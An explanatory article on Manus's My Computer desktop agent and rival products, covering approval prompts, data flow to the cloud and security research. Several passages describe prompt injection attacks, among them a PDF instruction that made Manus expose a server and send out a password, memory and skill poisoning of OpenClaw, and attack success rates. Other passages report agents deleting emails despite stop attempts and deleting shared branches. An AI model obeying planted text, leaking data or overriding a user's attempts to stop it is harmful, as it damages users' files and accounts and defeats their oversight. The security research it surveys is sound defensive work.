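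Manus started with Telegram, an odd choice for a company whose owner, Meta, also owns WhatsApp. The Decoder's *Manus new "Agents" mode arrives on Telegram first despite Meta owning WhatsApp* offered two possible reasons, both of them guesses. China was still reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, which may have discouraged Meta from combining the products, or Meta may have wanted to test a fragile technology away from its own brand.

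On the day of the announcement, Manus co-founder Zhang Tao promised support for WhatsApp, LINE, Slack and Discord very soon, as well as Windows and Mac apps that would let Manus operate a user's computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manus launches personal AI agents in Telegram* (2026). My Computer appeared 28 days later. Manus had also added support for skills on 27 January, so within seven weeks it had adopted three of the ideas that made OpenClaw popular. Skills had spread well beyond OpenClaw by then, and Manus may have got the idea elsewhere.

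The chat feature survived its difficult start and is now part of Cue, an app that Manus launched in late September 2026 and that gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet (Constantin, 2026, *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email*). Manus' *Can I connect multiple messaging Agents at once in Cue?* lists support for iMessage, Telegram, LINE and Slack, while WhatsApp and Discord are still missing.

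### Perplexity's two Computers

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched a cloud service called Computer on 25 February 2026. On 11 March it announced Personal Computer, which connects that service to the user's Mac.

At launch, Perplexity's Computer divided each task among 19 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Google's Gemini did in-depth research, and xAI's Grok handled quick, simple jobs. Only subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan could use it. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Goldman (2026) in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that "the orchestration is the product" and the model is only a tool. Like Manus, Perplexity faced doubts about why customers should pay a company that relies on other firms' leading models.

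Srinivas also criticized running an agent on the user's machine. He compared OpenClaw to malware because its broad access to files, passwords and settings could easily lead to damaged data or exposed secrets. He said Perplexity's own engineers had taken a long time to set up OpenClaw, whereas "even your mom" could delegate tasks to Computer.

Fourteen days after launching Computer, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, software for Apple's Mac mini desktop. The customer had to supply the machine and leave it running. The software gave Perplexity's agent continuous access to local files and apps, and to services such as Gmail and Slack, so that it could react to events while the user was away. The planning and reasoning stayed in the cloud, according to Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer*. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) reports that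 sensitive actions needed the user's approval, that the software kept a full record of each session, and that a "kill switch" let the user stop the agent at once.

These controls address part of Srinivas's objection to OpenClaw. Requiring approval can prevent a harmful action if the software recognises it as sensitive and the user reads the request. A record and a kill switch mostly help after something has gone wrong. The agent still had very broad access.

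Many OpenClaw users ran it on a separate Mac mini. A dedicated machine can stay on all night, and if it contains nothing important, an agent can't do much damage. But then the machine is nearly as empty as a cloud sandbox, and the user has to copy over any files the agent needs. Perplexity wanted its agent to have the user's files and signed-in apps, which gives up most of the protection of an empty machine.

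In mid-March customers could only join a waitlist for Personal Computer. Perplexity began releasing it to Max subscribers on 16 April, a month after Manus released My Computer for Mac and Windows. By then it could run on any Mac with macOS 14 or later, though Perplexity still recommended a Mac mini, and users could open it by pressing both Command keys. According to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), it created files in a sandbox and its actions were reversible. That is unlikely to be true of everything an agent does with an email account. On 7 May Perplexity extended access to Pro and Enterprise customers.

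### The designs in mid-March 2026

My Computer planned in the cloud and ran commands directly on the user's machine, which made it most similar to Personal Computer. OpenClaw and Cowork both kept the harness on the user's machine, but Cowork ran its commands inside a virtual machine and OpenClaw normally did not.

| Product | Where planning happened | Where commands ran | What isolated them | Who approved actions | Price |
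|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Harness on the user's machine or server; model there or in the cloud | The user's machine or server | Nothing, unless the user set up a sandbox | Depended on the user's settings | Free, plus the cost of the model |
| Claude Cowork | Harness on the user's computer; model in the cloud | A Linux virtual machine on that computer | The virtual machine, except for attached folders | The user, for significant actions | From $20 a month |
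| Manus in Your Chat | Manus's cloud | Manus's cloud | A separate virtual machine in the cloud | The agent acted freely inside its sandbox | Free or paid plan, with tasks charged in credits |
| Perplexity Computer | Perplexity's cloud | Perplexity's cloud | A locked-down cloud environment | The agent worked mostly unattended | $200 a month |
| Perplexity Personal Computer (waitlist only) | Perplexity's cloud | The user's Mac mini and Perplexity's cloud | A sandbox for new files, as described at the April release | The user, for sensitive actions | $200 a month, plus a Mac mini |

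## The March 2026 launch and how My Computer works

Manus released its desktop app on 16 March 2026, five days after Perplexity announced Personal Computer. Manus' *Introducing My Computer* described My Computer as the app's core capability and as a way to overcome the limits of the cloud sandbox.

That week Manus also added connectors to Meta's Ads Manager, Instagram and Instagram's marketplace for creators, according to PYMNTS's *Manus Debuts App to Link AI Agents to Personal PCs*. Those connectors were clearly related to Meta's ownership of Manus, but the announcement of My Computer doesn't mention Meta, and the feature as Manus described it didn't depend on Meta.

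### Supported systems, price and set-up

My Computer needs Windows 10 or 11, or a Mac with an Apple M-series chip, although Manus announced it for "all macOS and Windows users". According to Manus' *Troubleshooting the "My Computer" Feature Not Appearing or Connecting*, it doesn't work on Intel Macs, older versions of Windows or any version of Linux. On the same page, Manus warns of "compatibility gaps" with macOS Tahoe, released in September 2025, so even someone with an up-to-date Mac could have trouble. People with unsupported computers had to use Manus in a web browser, where My Computer isn't available.

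The app was free to download, and its tasks used ordinary Manus credits. The $20-a-month plan cost $17 a month with annual billing, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's Manus launches desktop app for Mac and Windows with AI agent* (2026). Claw Times, citing Manus's pricing page, put the upper end of the pricing at $200 a month for 40,000 credits. That is half a cent per credit, the same rate as on the $20 plan.

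On its *OpenClaw alternative* page, aimed at people considering OpenClaw, Manus promised that subscribers would "never get a surprise bill". A subscription makes the monthly bill predictable, but not the number of credits a task will use.

Users could set up the app without opening a terminal. They ran an ordinary installer, signed in to a Manus account, opened My Computer, clicked "Add Folder" and picked a folder. The operating system might then ask them to confirm that the app could open it. These steps determined which folder the agent could work in. Manus handled approval for changes to files separately, one command at a time.

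### Renaming 300 invoices

The trace below uses the accountant's invoices to illustrate how My Computer divides a task between the laptop and the cloud. Manus used this task in its announcement but didn't give the commands, so the file names, commands and results are invented, and the real agent may well do the job differently.

Suppose the folder contains 300 PDFs with names like "scan0147.pdf". Most come from suppliers who use the same invoicing service, which prints "Date:" and "Supplier:" near the top of each invoice. Nine are photographs of paper invoices. The accountant wants names like "2026-02-14 Harlow Paper.pdf" and types the request into the app.

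The cloud model starts with the request and the folder's location, but no part of any invoice. The last column of the table shows what the model receives after each command.

| Turn | Command the model sends | What happens on the laptop | What returns to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` (list the folder) | The terminal lists the files | 300 uninformative file names |
| 2 | `pdftotext scan0147.pdf -` | A small program extracts the text of one invoice | All the text of that invoice, including the amount and the supplier's bank details |
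| 3 | Save a script as rename.py | A new file of about ten lines appears | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 4 | `python3 rename.py` | The script opens all 300 invoices and renames 291 | The names of the nine files it couldn't read |
| 5 | Convert those nine files to images | A program makes the images | Nine complete pictures of invoices |
| 6 | Rename the nine files | The terminal renames them | Confirmation |
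| 7 | `ls` | The terminal lists the files again | 300 new file names |

The script from turn 3 might look like this:

```
import pathlib, re, subprocess

for pdf in sorted(pathlib.Path(".").glob("*.pdf")):
    text = subprocess.run(["pdftotext", str(pdf), "-"],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
    date = re.search(r"Date: (\S+)", text)
    supplier = re.search(r"Supplier: (.+)", text)
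    if date and supplier:
        pdf.rename(f"{date[1]} {supplier[1]}.pdf")
    else:
        print("Could not read", pdf)
```

The "for" line repeats the indented lines for every PDF in the folder. Each time, the script extracts the text, looks for a date and a supplier, and renames the file if it finds both. The program that extracts the text, pdftotext, is free but doesn't come with macOS, so the agent might have to install it first.

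The accountant approves turn 4 with one click, and 291 files are renamed within a few seconds. Without the photographs, the same click would have renamed all 300. The command would be just as short for 30,000 files.

That command, "python3 rename.py", is little help to someone deciding whether to approve it, because it doesn't include the old or new file names. To find out what it will do, the accountant would have to read the script at turn 3, and most accountants don't read Python.

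The script also gives two invoices the same name if a supplier sent both on the same day, a fault that even a programmer might miss. On a Mac, Python replaces the first file with the second without warning, while on Windows the script stops with an error. With three such pairs on a Mac, the list at turn 7 would have 297 names instead of 300. The agent might notice the difference, but three invoices would already be gone. Manus now advises users to ask for a list of every planned change before a bulk job. That list would show the duplicate names, but the accountant would have to spot them among 300 lines.

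### Allow Once and Always Allow

In the announcement, Manus promised that "every terminal command requires your explicit approval before execution." Users could choose Allow Once to review each operation separately, or Always Allow, which was meant to save time on tasks they trusted.

The promise held fully only for people who never chose Always Allow. Manus didn't explain in the announcement how much that choice covered. It could have covered only repeats of the same command, or every later command in the task. Standing approval to list a folder is fairly harmless, but approval to run Python would cover almost anything, because the command that renames the invoices and a command that deletes them could both begin with "python3".

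Some of the uses Manus advertised seem to need Always Allow. Users could schedule local jobs, such as tidying the Downloads folder every morning or writing a weekly report from files on the computer, but these wouldn't save much work if the user had to approve every command. Tasks started from a phone have the same problem unless the phone can also show the approval requests, which Manus didn't mention.

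Manus's page *OpenClaw alternative* soon gave two versions of the rule. It says "you approve every command", and further down that the agent asks permission "before doing anything critical". The second version is closer to the looser rule that was in Manus's help centre by May.

### What leaves the computer

Two days after the launch, The Next Web wrote that the agent could handle local files and applications "without the user having to upload anything to a server". This is right in that the accountant doesn't have to drag 300 invoices into a browser window. However, some of the invoices' contents do leave the laptop, though readers could easily conclude otherwise from that description.

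The agent plans in the cloud, so whatever it reads is sent there too. Manus's current manual, which dates from after the September renaming, describes this design. The basic design was probably the same in March, since the announcement described My Computer as a "combination of cloud intelligence and local compute".

In the trace, the agent sends much more of some invoices to the cloud than of others. It sends all the text of scan0147.pdf at turn 2 and pictures of the nine paper invoices at turn 5. The script opens the other 290 on the laptop and prints nothing about them, so their amounts and bank details stay there. The list at turn 7 then sends the date and supplier of every invoice to the cloud, because the file names now include them.

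This assumes that the app returns only what each command prints, as such harnesses usually do. The manual doesn't distinguish between files the model reads and files a local script reads for it. The distinction matters a lot for confidential documents, and a user can try to take advantage of it by asking the agent to look at one harmless sample and then write a script.

If every supplier used a different layout, the agent couldn't rely on one sample. It might read an invoice from each supplier, or read them all. At an assumed 500 tokens each, 300 invoices come to 150,000 tokens, which would be expensive to keep in the record and too much for some models to take in at once. So an agent that tries to save tokens will often keep more of the user's data on the laptop as a side effect.

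Some features send whole files. For example, when a user saves a version of a website built on the computer, Manus uploads a copy of the site's code.

The folder the user chooses may not limit what the agent can read, either. In *OpenClaw alternative*, Manus wrote that the agent "only works inside the folders you choose". But according to the current manual, even the stricter permission modes restrict only changes to files, and commands can still read any file the user's account can open. Either Manus has changed the app since the spring or its marketing overstated the restriction. The manual also warns against choosing a folder that contains passwords, keys or personal data the task doesn't need. This doesn't help the accountant much, because the sensitive data is in the invoices themselves.

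### The company's examples

Manus, which sells the product, chose the launch examples, and most were hypothetical. It asked readers to "consider" a florist and "imagine" an accountant. It presented only one example, a subtitle app, as something that had happened.

A Manus employee challenged the agent to build a Mac app that would translate meetings and display subtitles in real time. The agent wrote it in Swift, Apple's programming language, and used terminal commands for everything from creating the project to debugging and packaging it. Manus reported that the app was working after 20 minutes and that the employee hadn't written any code or opened Xcode, Apple's program for building apps.

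The 20-minute figure is believable, since coding agents handle small apps with a clear purpose well. The example also shows an advantage of working on the user's own machine, because an agent needs Apple's tools to build and test a Mac app. But Manus did not say how accurate the translation was, whether the subtitles kept up with the speakers, or how many attempts came before this one, so it is unclear whether the app would be useful in a meeting, even if it starts without errors.

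The florist has thousands of photos of bouquets, potted plants and customers in one folder. She tells Manus to organise them, and it identifies what is in each picture, creates a folder for each category and moves the photos "in minutes". If there were 3,000 photos and the job took ten minutes, Manus would have to identify five photos a second, which is possible only if it processes many at once or uses small copies.

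This is also harder than the invoices because a script that can find the word "Supplier" in a document can't recognise a potted plant, so a model has to look at every photo. If that model runs in the cloud, thousands of pictures leave the computer, including those of the florist's customers. Manus didn't explain where the model would run.

Another launch idea could solve that problem. Manus said many people have a powerful graphics processor that is idle most of the time, and suggested using it to train a machine learning model or run a language model. Graphics processors suit both jobs because they can do many similar calculations at once. The florist's computer could in principle run an image recognition model and send the agent in the cloud only a label for each photo, such as "bouquet". Manus didn't suggest this combination, and it gave no speeds or results for any task on a graphics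 processor. It also proposed turning a rarely used Mac mini into an assistant that is always available, as many OpenClaw users had already done.

In the last example, Manus fetches a contract from a computer at home and emails it to a client. To attach the contract, the agent has to send the whole file off the computer. So one of Manus's own examples, published two days before The Next Web's article, involved an upload, even if the user didn't have to do it by hand. If the agent attaches the wrong contract, the user can't reliably take the email back.

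On 2 April, Manus gave a longer example in *Which AI Agent Should You Choose*, its comparison with OpenClaw. Sarah, an invented marketing manager, wants to follow a competitor's blog. Every morning Manus checks for a new post, summarises it, adds the summary to her team's database in Notion (an app for shared notes) and saves a PDF of the post to a folder on her desktop. Only the last step needs My Computer, so the feature mainly saves her from downloading the file herself.

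### Whether Manus ran on Meta's models

The Next Web also wrote that Manus ran on "Meta's own proprietary model stack", and that the company said this made the agent more consistent and capable. The claim about Meta's models is probably wrong, which matters to users because it concerns which company's model reads their files.

Manus didn't name any model in its launch announcement. On its *OpenClaw alternative* page, which had a banner about being part of Meta, it promised only "advanced models included". The company had used other firms' models, including Claude, until shortly before Meta's purchase. *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes Manus as relying on models from Anthropic and others in December 2025.

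For The Next Web to be right, Manus would have had to replace those models in the eleven weeks between the announcement of Meta's purchase and the launch. That is possible, because Manus had designed its harness to make changing models easy, but it's hard to see which Meta model it would have used. Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April, more than three weeks after the launch, and used it first in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's earlier models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them, so "proprietary" would be an odd word for them.

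The Next Web's own article also fits poorly with the claim, since it reported that Meta was still preparing to combine Manus's agent with Avocado, a new family of Meta models. Claw Times quoted a Meta spokesperson telling CNBC that the Manus team was "deeply integrated" into Meta, but a team can join a new company without changing the model in its product.

Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, provides the account closest in time to the launch. At the end of March 2026, its profile of Manus described the agent as using Claude. That passage discusses no release later than version 1.6 from December, so the information may have been a few months old.

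Manus' July page *Built-in AI Capabilities* offers a further hint. It lists ten models that people could use in web apps they built with Manus: four from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, two from Google and none from Meta. But the list isn't about the agent's own model, and by July China had already ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Manus was therefore probably still using Claude for much of the agent's work when My Computer came out. Manus hasn't confirmed that, and it could have been using several models at once, as it had before.

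### Reception

Most of the first articles retold the announcement. Hall's *Meta's Manus launches 'My Computer'*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, quoted the florist and accountant examples and correctly noted that the Mac version needed Apple's own chips. PYMNTS used the same two examples. Neither article included a test of the app.

Poddar (2026) asked in the headline of *Meta's Manus drops desktop AI* whether My Computer marked the end of cloud-only agents. It didn't, even at Manus, which began renting out its Cloud Computer the following month. The Next Web asked whether people who found OpenClaw too complicated would trust a Meta product on their own machines. With a new owner, that question no longer applies to Manus in the same form, but the agent still needs as much access as before.

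My Computer received 512 votes on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products, and was the top product there on 17 March, according to hunted.space's *Automate files, apps, and workflows with Manus Desktop* (2026). Those votes measure interest on launch day, and many of the voters may never have installed the app. Only five people left reviews, averaging four stars out of five.

Chaubey's *My Computer by Manus AI* introduced the product with a list of features from the announcement. In the replies, Sviatoslav Dvoretskii asked whether users had to approve each command individually or could set rules for different types. Tomson asked how Manus would keep passwords and sensitive files from leaking during automated work, and Olia Nemirovski asked whether a task sent to a sleeping computer would wait or fail. According to Manus's current manual, the agent can't reach a computer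 that is asleep, which answers only part of Nemirovski's question.

A commenter called Sarrah asked whether Manus still used up credits without finishing tasks, which suggests that some people remembered the cloud agent's early problems. Another asked if the app was a clone of Claude's desktop app. Jason Rivard saw the same resemblance and was happy with it. Fabian Jeckel, one of the few commenters who had clearly tried My Computer, wrote that so far it ran "smoother than Claude's Dispatcher".

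These comments are too brief to show how well the agent works. The Remote Labor Index doesn't settle the question either, because it gave every agent each project's files. An agent on a real laptop may first have to find the right contract among several drafts with similar names.

AI Tool Daily (2026), a small newsletter that recommends a new tool every day, published the most specific hands-on report. Its writer asked Manus to organise a downloads folder by file type, and it sorted more than 200 files in 40 seconds, without deleting any and at no charge. The result is plausible, but this was about the easiest job the writer could have chosen, and a much easier test than the florist's photos. A file's type is normally part of its name, so the agent could sort the whole folder with one short command, without opening any files.

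## What can go wrong, and how far approval prompts help

In its launch announcement, Manus promised that users would approve every terminal command. But in its help centre, it wrote that once a user authorises a folder, the agent "runs commands automatically" and asks only about sensitive ones. That page was online on 1 May 2026, and Manus had last updated it more than a month earlier, so the looser rule appeared within about two weeks of the launch. Manus either loosened its rule soon after the launch or never applied the strict one. The original promise was still on its website in late August.

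Manus didn't explain the conflict on either page, and it doesn't seem to have used its product posts to announce a change. The help page is probably the accurate one, since Manus wrote it for people who already used the app and could see how often approval prompts appeared.

The accountant renaming 300 invoices would have seen seven approval requests under the launch promise, one for each command. Under the help-centre rule, there might be one or none, depending on whether "python3 rename.py" counts as "sensitive", a word Manus didn't define. The user's main decision therefore became which folder to add, while Manus decided which commands needed approval. Someone who had read only the announcement might add a whole home folder, expecting Manus to ask before doing anything there.

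According to the help page, users approving a risky operation could limit the permission to the current task or path, which is much safer than permanently approving Python everywhere. The announcement left the scope of approvals vague.

### Three kinds of harm

An agent can do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code), and it issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another said "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The accountant's script has the same kind of flaw, since it overwrites an invoice when two would get the same name.

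In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. The model receives the user's request, the contents of files and the results of commands as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences to obey. If a stranger emails the accountant an invoice containing an instruction to the agent, the model may follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these attacks are hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* points out that a model on the user's own machine has the same weakness as one in the cloud.

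In the invoice example, only the script reads most of the invoices, and it can't follow instructions planted in them. But it copies each supplier's name into a file name that the model later reads, so a short instruction planted there could still reach the model.

A prompt injection or a mistake can also send private data off the computer, through a connector such as Gmail or a command that uses the network. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude prepared to post a script on a public website to share it for debugging. Nobody can reliably recall a file once a stranger has it, whereas a deleted file may still exist in a backup.

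Local access and email are particularly risky together. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product by the security firm Adversa AI, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can send information out. An email account provides all three, since anyone can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send mail. It may also receive the links that reset the user's other passwords. My Computer adds the files on the computer to that private data. Manus's launch example of emailing a contract from a home computer needs both local access and email.

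### What happened with OpenClaw

In February 2026, three weeks before My Computer came out, an OpenClaw agent started deleting the email of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of messages and ignored her attempts to stop it remotely, so she had to intervene in person. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, while an academic quoted by Fortune (2026) said it deleted the entire inbox. The story comes from Yue herself, and "hundreds" seems the safest estimate.

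Yue had tried the agent in a pilot, with an instruction to check with her. Her main inbox was apparently much bigger, and the record of the task grew too long for the model. OpenClaw then compacted the record into a shorter version that left out the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as still unsure of the full cause. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

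Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the record, so the agent could lose it. A harness that blocks a command until someone clicks a button works regardless of what the model remembers. Her failed attempts to stop the agent also matter for My Computer, because Manus encouraged people to start tasks from a phone while their computer was at home.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw more systematically. The researchers ran it on a Mac mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, and tried 12 kinds of harm with each of four models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The researchers verified this outside the agent, for example by checking that an email had arrived or that Stripe had issued a refund.

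Before any tampering, the agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. The researchers then planted false information in the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions and made a related request, usually in a later session. The rate of harmful actions rose to 74.4% when they altered its memory, 68.3% when they added a malicious skill, and 64.3% when they altered the description of its role and owner. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

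These figures measure what happens after an attacker has planted something, not how often OpenClaw users suffer such attacks. They do point to a risk in moving an agent from the cloud to a laptop. A folder on the user's computer outlasts a cloud sandbox, so a planted file can affect every later task that reads it.

Some of OpenClaw's problems were more conventional. IBM describes a flaw called ClawJacked that let a malicious website take over an agent on the visitor's computer by brute force, or repeated guessing. IBM classifies it as prompt injection, but it sounds more like an ordinary break-in, and reading approval requests carefully would do little to stop it.

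### Security findings on Manus

Researchers have also hijacked Manus, though the published attacks were on its cloud agent and browser extension, not on My Computer. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described one in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. He put an instruction at the end of a PDF and had Manus summarise it. Manus obeyed the instruction without asking the user to confirm any step. It opened part of its virtual machine to the internet, found the password in a settings file and sent it to a server he controlled.

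Rehberger could then control the whole machine, but that machine was a sandbox. The same instruction on a laptop could have exposed far more. He reported the problem to Manus on 1 June 2025 and exchanged several messages with the company, but when he published, he still didn't know whether Manus would fix the weaknesses.

Adversa summarises a later finding by the security company Aurascape, a set of three attacks called SilentBridge. None required the user to click on anything, and each had a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10. They gave the attacker full control of the sandbox and extracted data from Gmail. The Gmail extraction is more worrying for users of My Computer, because a connector gives the agent the same access to an account wherever its commands run.

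Adversa gave Manus 2 points out of 15 for its defences. The score covers the cloud agent's default settings and is based on Manus's documentation and other people's research, so it is weak evidence about the approval rules in the desktop app.

*Manus Rubra* (2025), by another security firm, Mindgard, examines Browser Operator, the extension that lets Manus work in the user's own browser. Mindgard's researchers used it to collect login cookies from any website and upload them elsewhere. A login cookie keeps a user signed in, so someone who steals it can often use the account without a password. The firm compared the extension to malware, and admitted that it had written the article faster than usual.

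Mindgard's test shows how much a hijacker could reach, but not how easy the agent is to hijack, because Mindgard didn't hijack it with planted text. Mindgard also criticised the approval request. Manus asked once per conversation, without listing the websites or actions involved, and the user could only accept everything or refuse. More than 40,000 people installed the extension in its first week.

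### How often prompt injection works

Measured success rates for prompt injection in 2026 range from zero to 95%, mostly because the tests gave attackers very different opportunities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. About 3% of attempts worked, both overall and against agents that operated a computer through its screen. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

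Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker rarely would. But the success rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send more emails with almost no effort. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 140 attempts would give the attacker a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, shows the effect of persistence more directly. Prepared attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the attack text up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Making an agent change something was harder than making it give a false answer. Against Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded 8% of the time for changes and 41% for false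 answers.

An attack also works better when its goal is close to what the user wanted. In one of the two sets of tasks in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), single attempts with a fixed, unrelated goal worked at most 2.2% of the time. Attempts to steer the agent to a wrong result close to its real task worked 3.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For the accountant, a planted sentence that changes a date or a bank account number may therefore be more dangerous than one meant to obtain the whole folder, and it would also be harder to notice.

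The choice of model matters too. *Conartist* (2026) used an automated attacker that revises its strategy, and hijacked OpenClaw in 32% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 23% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against each of three recent Claude models running with an automatic safety check, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent with a similar check.

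Sonnet 5 was one of those three Claude models, so it had a perfect score in Trajectory Labs' test, but 31% of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against it. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to each target. It also counted only serious, irreversible harm, while *BrowseSafe++* included false answers. The perfect score suggests that mass-produced attacks rarely work on the best-protected agents. It is less reassuring for someone an attacker targets individually.

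None of these tests included Manus. Even if it still uses Claude for most of its work, its harness could make it more or less vulnerable than the agents tested.

### The case for approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop all three kinds of harm before they happen. The harness holds the command until the user answers, so planted text can't make it skip the prompt. This makes an approval prompt a stronger safeguard than telling the model to be careful. When Wang and colleagues added safety rules to OpenClaw's instructions, attacks on its memory still succeeded 55% of the time.

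However, an approval prompt appears only if the harness detects that an action needs approval. In November 2026 the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious webpage could extract private conversations from Meta's agent, Muse, without triggering an approval prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*. This was a laboratory demonstration, and Meta has since fixed the weaknesses. Manus's help-centre rule has the same potential gap, because a harmful command that Manus doesn't classify as sensitive runs without a prompt.

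For an approval prompt to stop an attack, the user also has to refuse. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the agent paused to ask for approval, even though a real user might have clicked "yes".

### Why people stop reading

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach, but even they must have read the plan.

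To test attention directly, Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files could be damaged. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic alternative. On the other hand, the testers had signed up for a coding study, and the accountant would probably find a dangerous command harder to recognise than they did. Even if the true catch rate is three times as high as measured, most dangerous commands get through.

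Many users also turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that approves any command for a general tool such as Python, and another 5% allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks disabled. These users are mostly programmers, who ought to know how much such a rule allows, and people who don't know have even less reason to leave the checks on.

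### Five harmful requests

Even a very attentive user will miss some harmful requests if there are enough of them. Suppose someone catches each one with probability 0.9, and each catch is independent of the others. The chance of catching all five of five harmful requests is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, at least one of the five is almost certain to get through.

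People don't catch each harmful request independently of the others, although assuming they do simplifies the calculation. Imagine someone who reads every request on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. This person also catches 90% of harmful requests on average. If all five arrive on one day, the chance that any get through is only 10%, but if one does, all five do. With independent catches, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000. Fatigue makes real users more like this person, so their mistakes will tend to come in clusters.

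### Automatic review, isolation, narrow folders and backups

The other remedies work at different points. Some make a harmful action less likely, while others limit or repair the damage.

| Remedy | Mistaken deletion | Planted instructions | Private data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Help if the user understands the command | Help if the action triggers a request | Help if sending triggers a request |
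| Automatic review | Catches many clear cases | Catches many, but a determined attacker may get through | Can block suspicious destinations |
| Isolation | Protects everything outside the sandbox | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Helps only if network access and connectors are limited too |
| Narrow folders | Limit which files the agent can damage | Don't stop the hijacking | Help only if they also limit reading |
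| Backups | Restore the files | Restore altered files | No help |

With automatic review, a second model handles most approval requests instead of the user. In Anthropic's version, this model receives the user's messages and the commands Claude is about to run, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Text planted in an invoice therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer also examines what a script will do before Claude runs it, so the reviewer would check the contents of "rename.py", which the accountant wouldn't. A separate check scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns Claude about them.

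Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person check as well would have raised the total to just under 90%. By the same calculation as before, at least one of five harmful commands would get past the reviewer alone 44% of the time.

The reviewer did less well in real work, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone too far, according to Anthropic's earlier article. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called the system arguably a step backwards for people who review every command carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

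Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI warns that its own automatic review can make mistakes. Manus Studio now has automatic review too, but Anthropic's results apply only to Anthropic's reviewer.

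Isolation can limit the damage even if nobody recognises a bad command. Rehberger's attack on Manus gave him access to one virtual machine, not a user's laptop. But Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs configuring for each new ability, and that access to the network or the main computer breaks the isolation. My Computer exists because users wanted the agent to have that access, so complete isolation would defeat its purpose.

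Users can compromise by limiting the agent to a narrow folder. A researcher who had found flaws in OpenClaw told 404 Media, "Don't give the agent access to everything just because it's convenient." In one business version of Claude's desktop app, Anthropic lets administrators list the folders that employees may attach, and the app checks a folder's real location so that a shortcut can't get around the list. Manus restricts only changes to files, so a narrow folder protects the accountant's other documents from damage but not from exposure.

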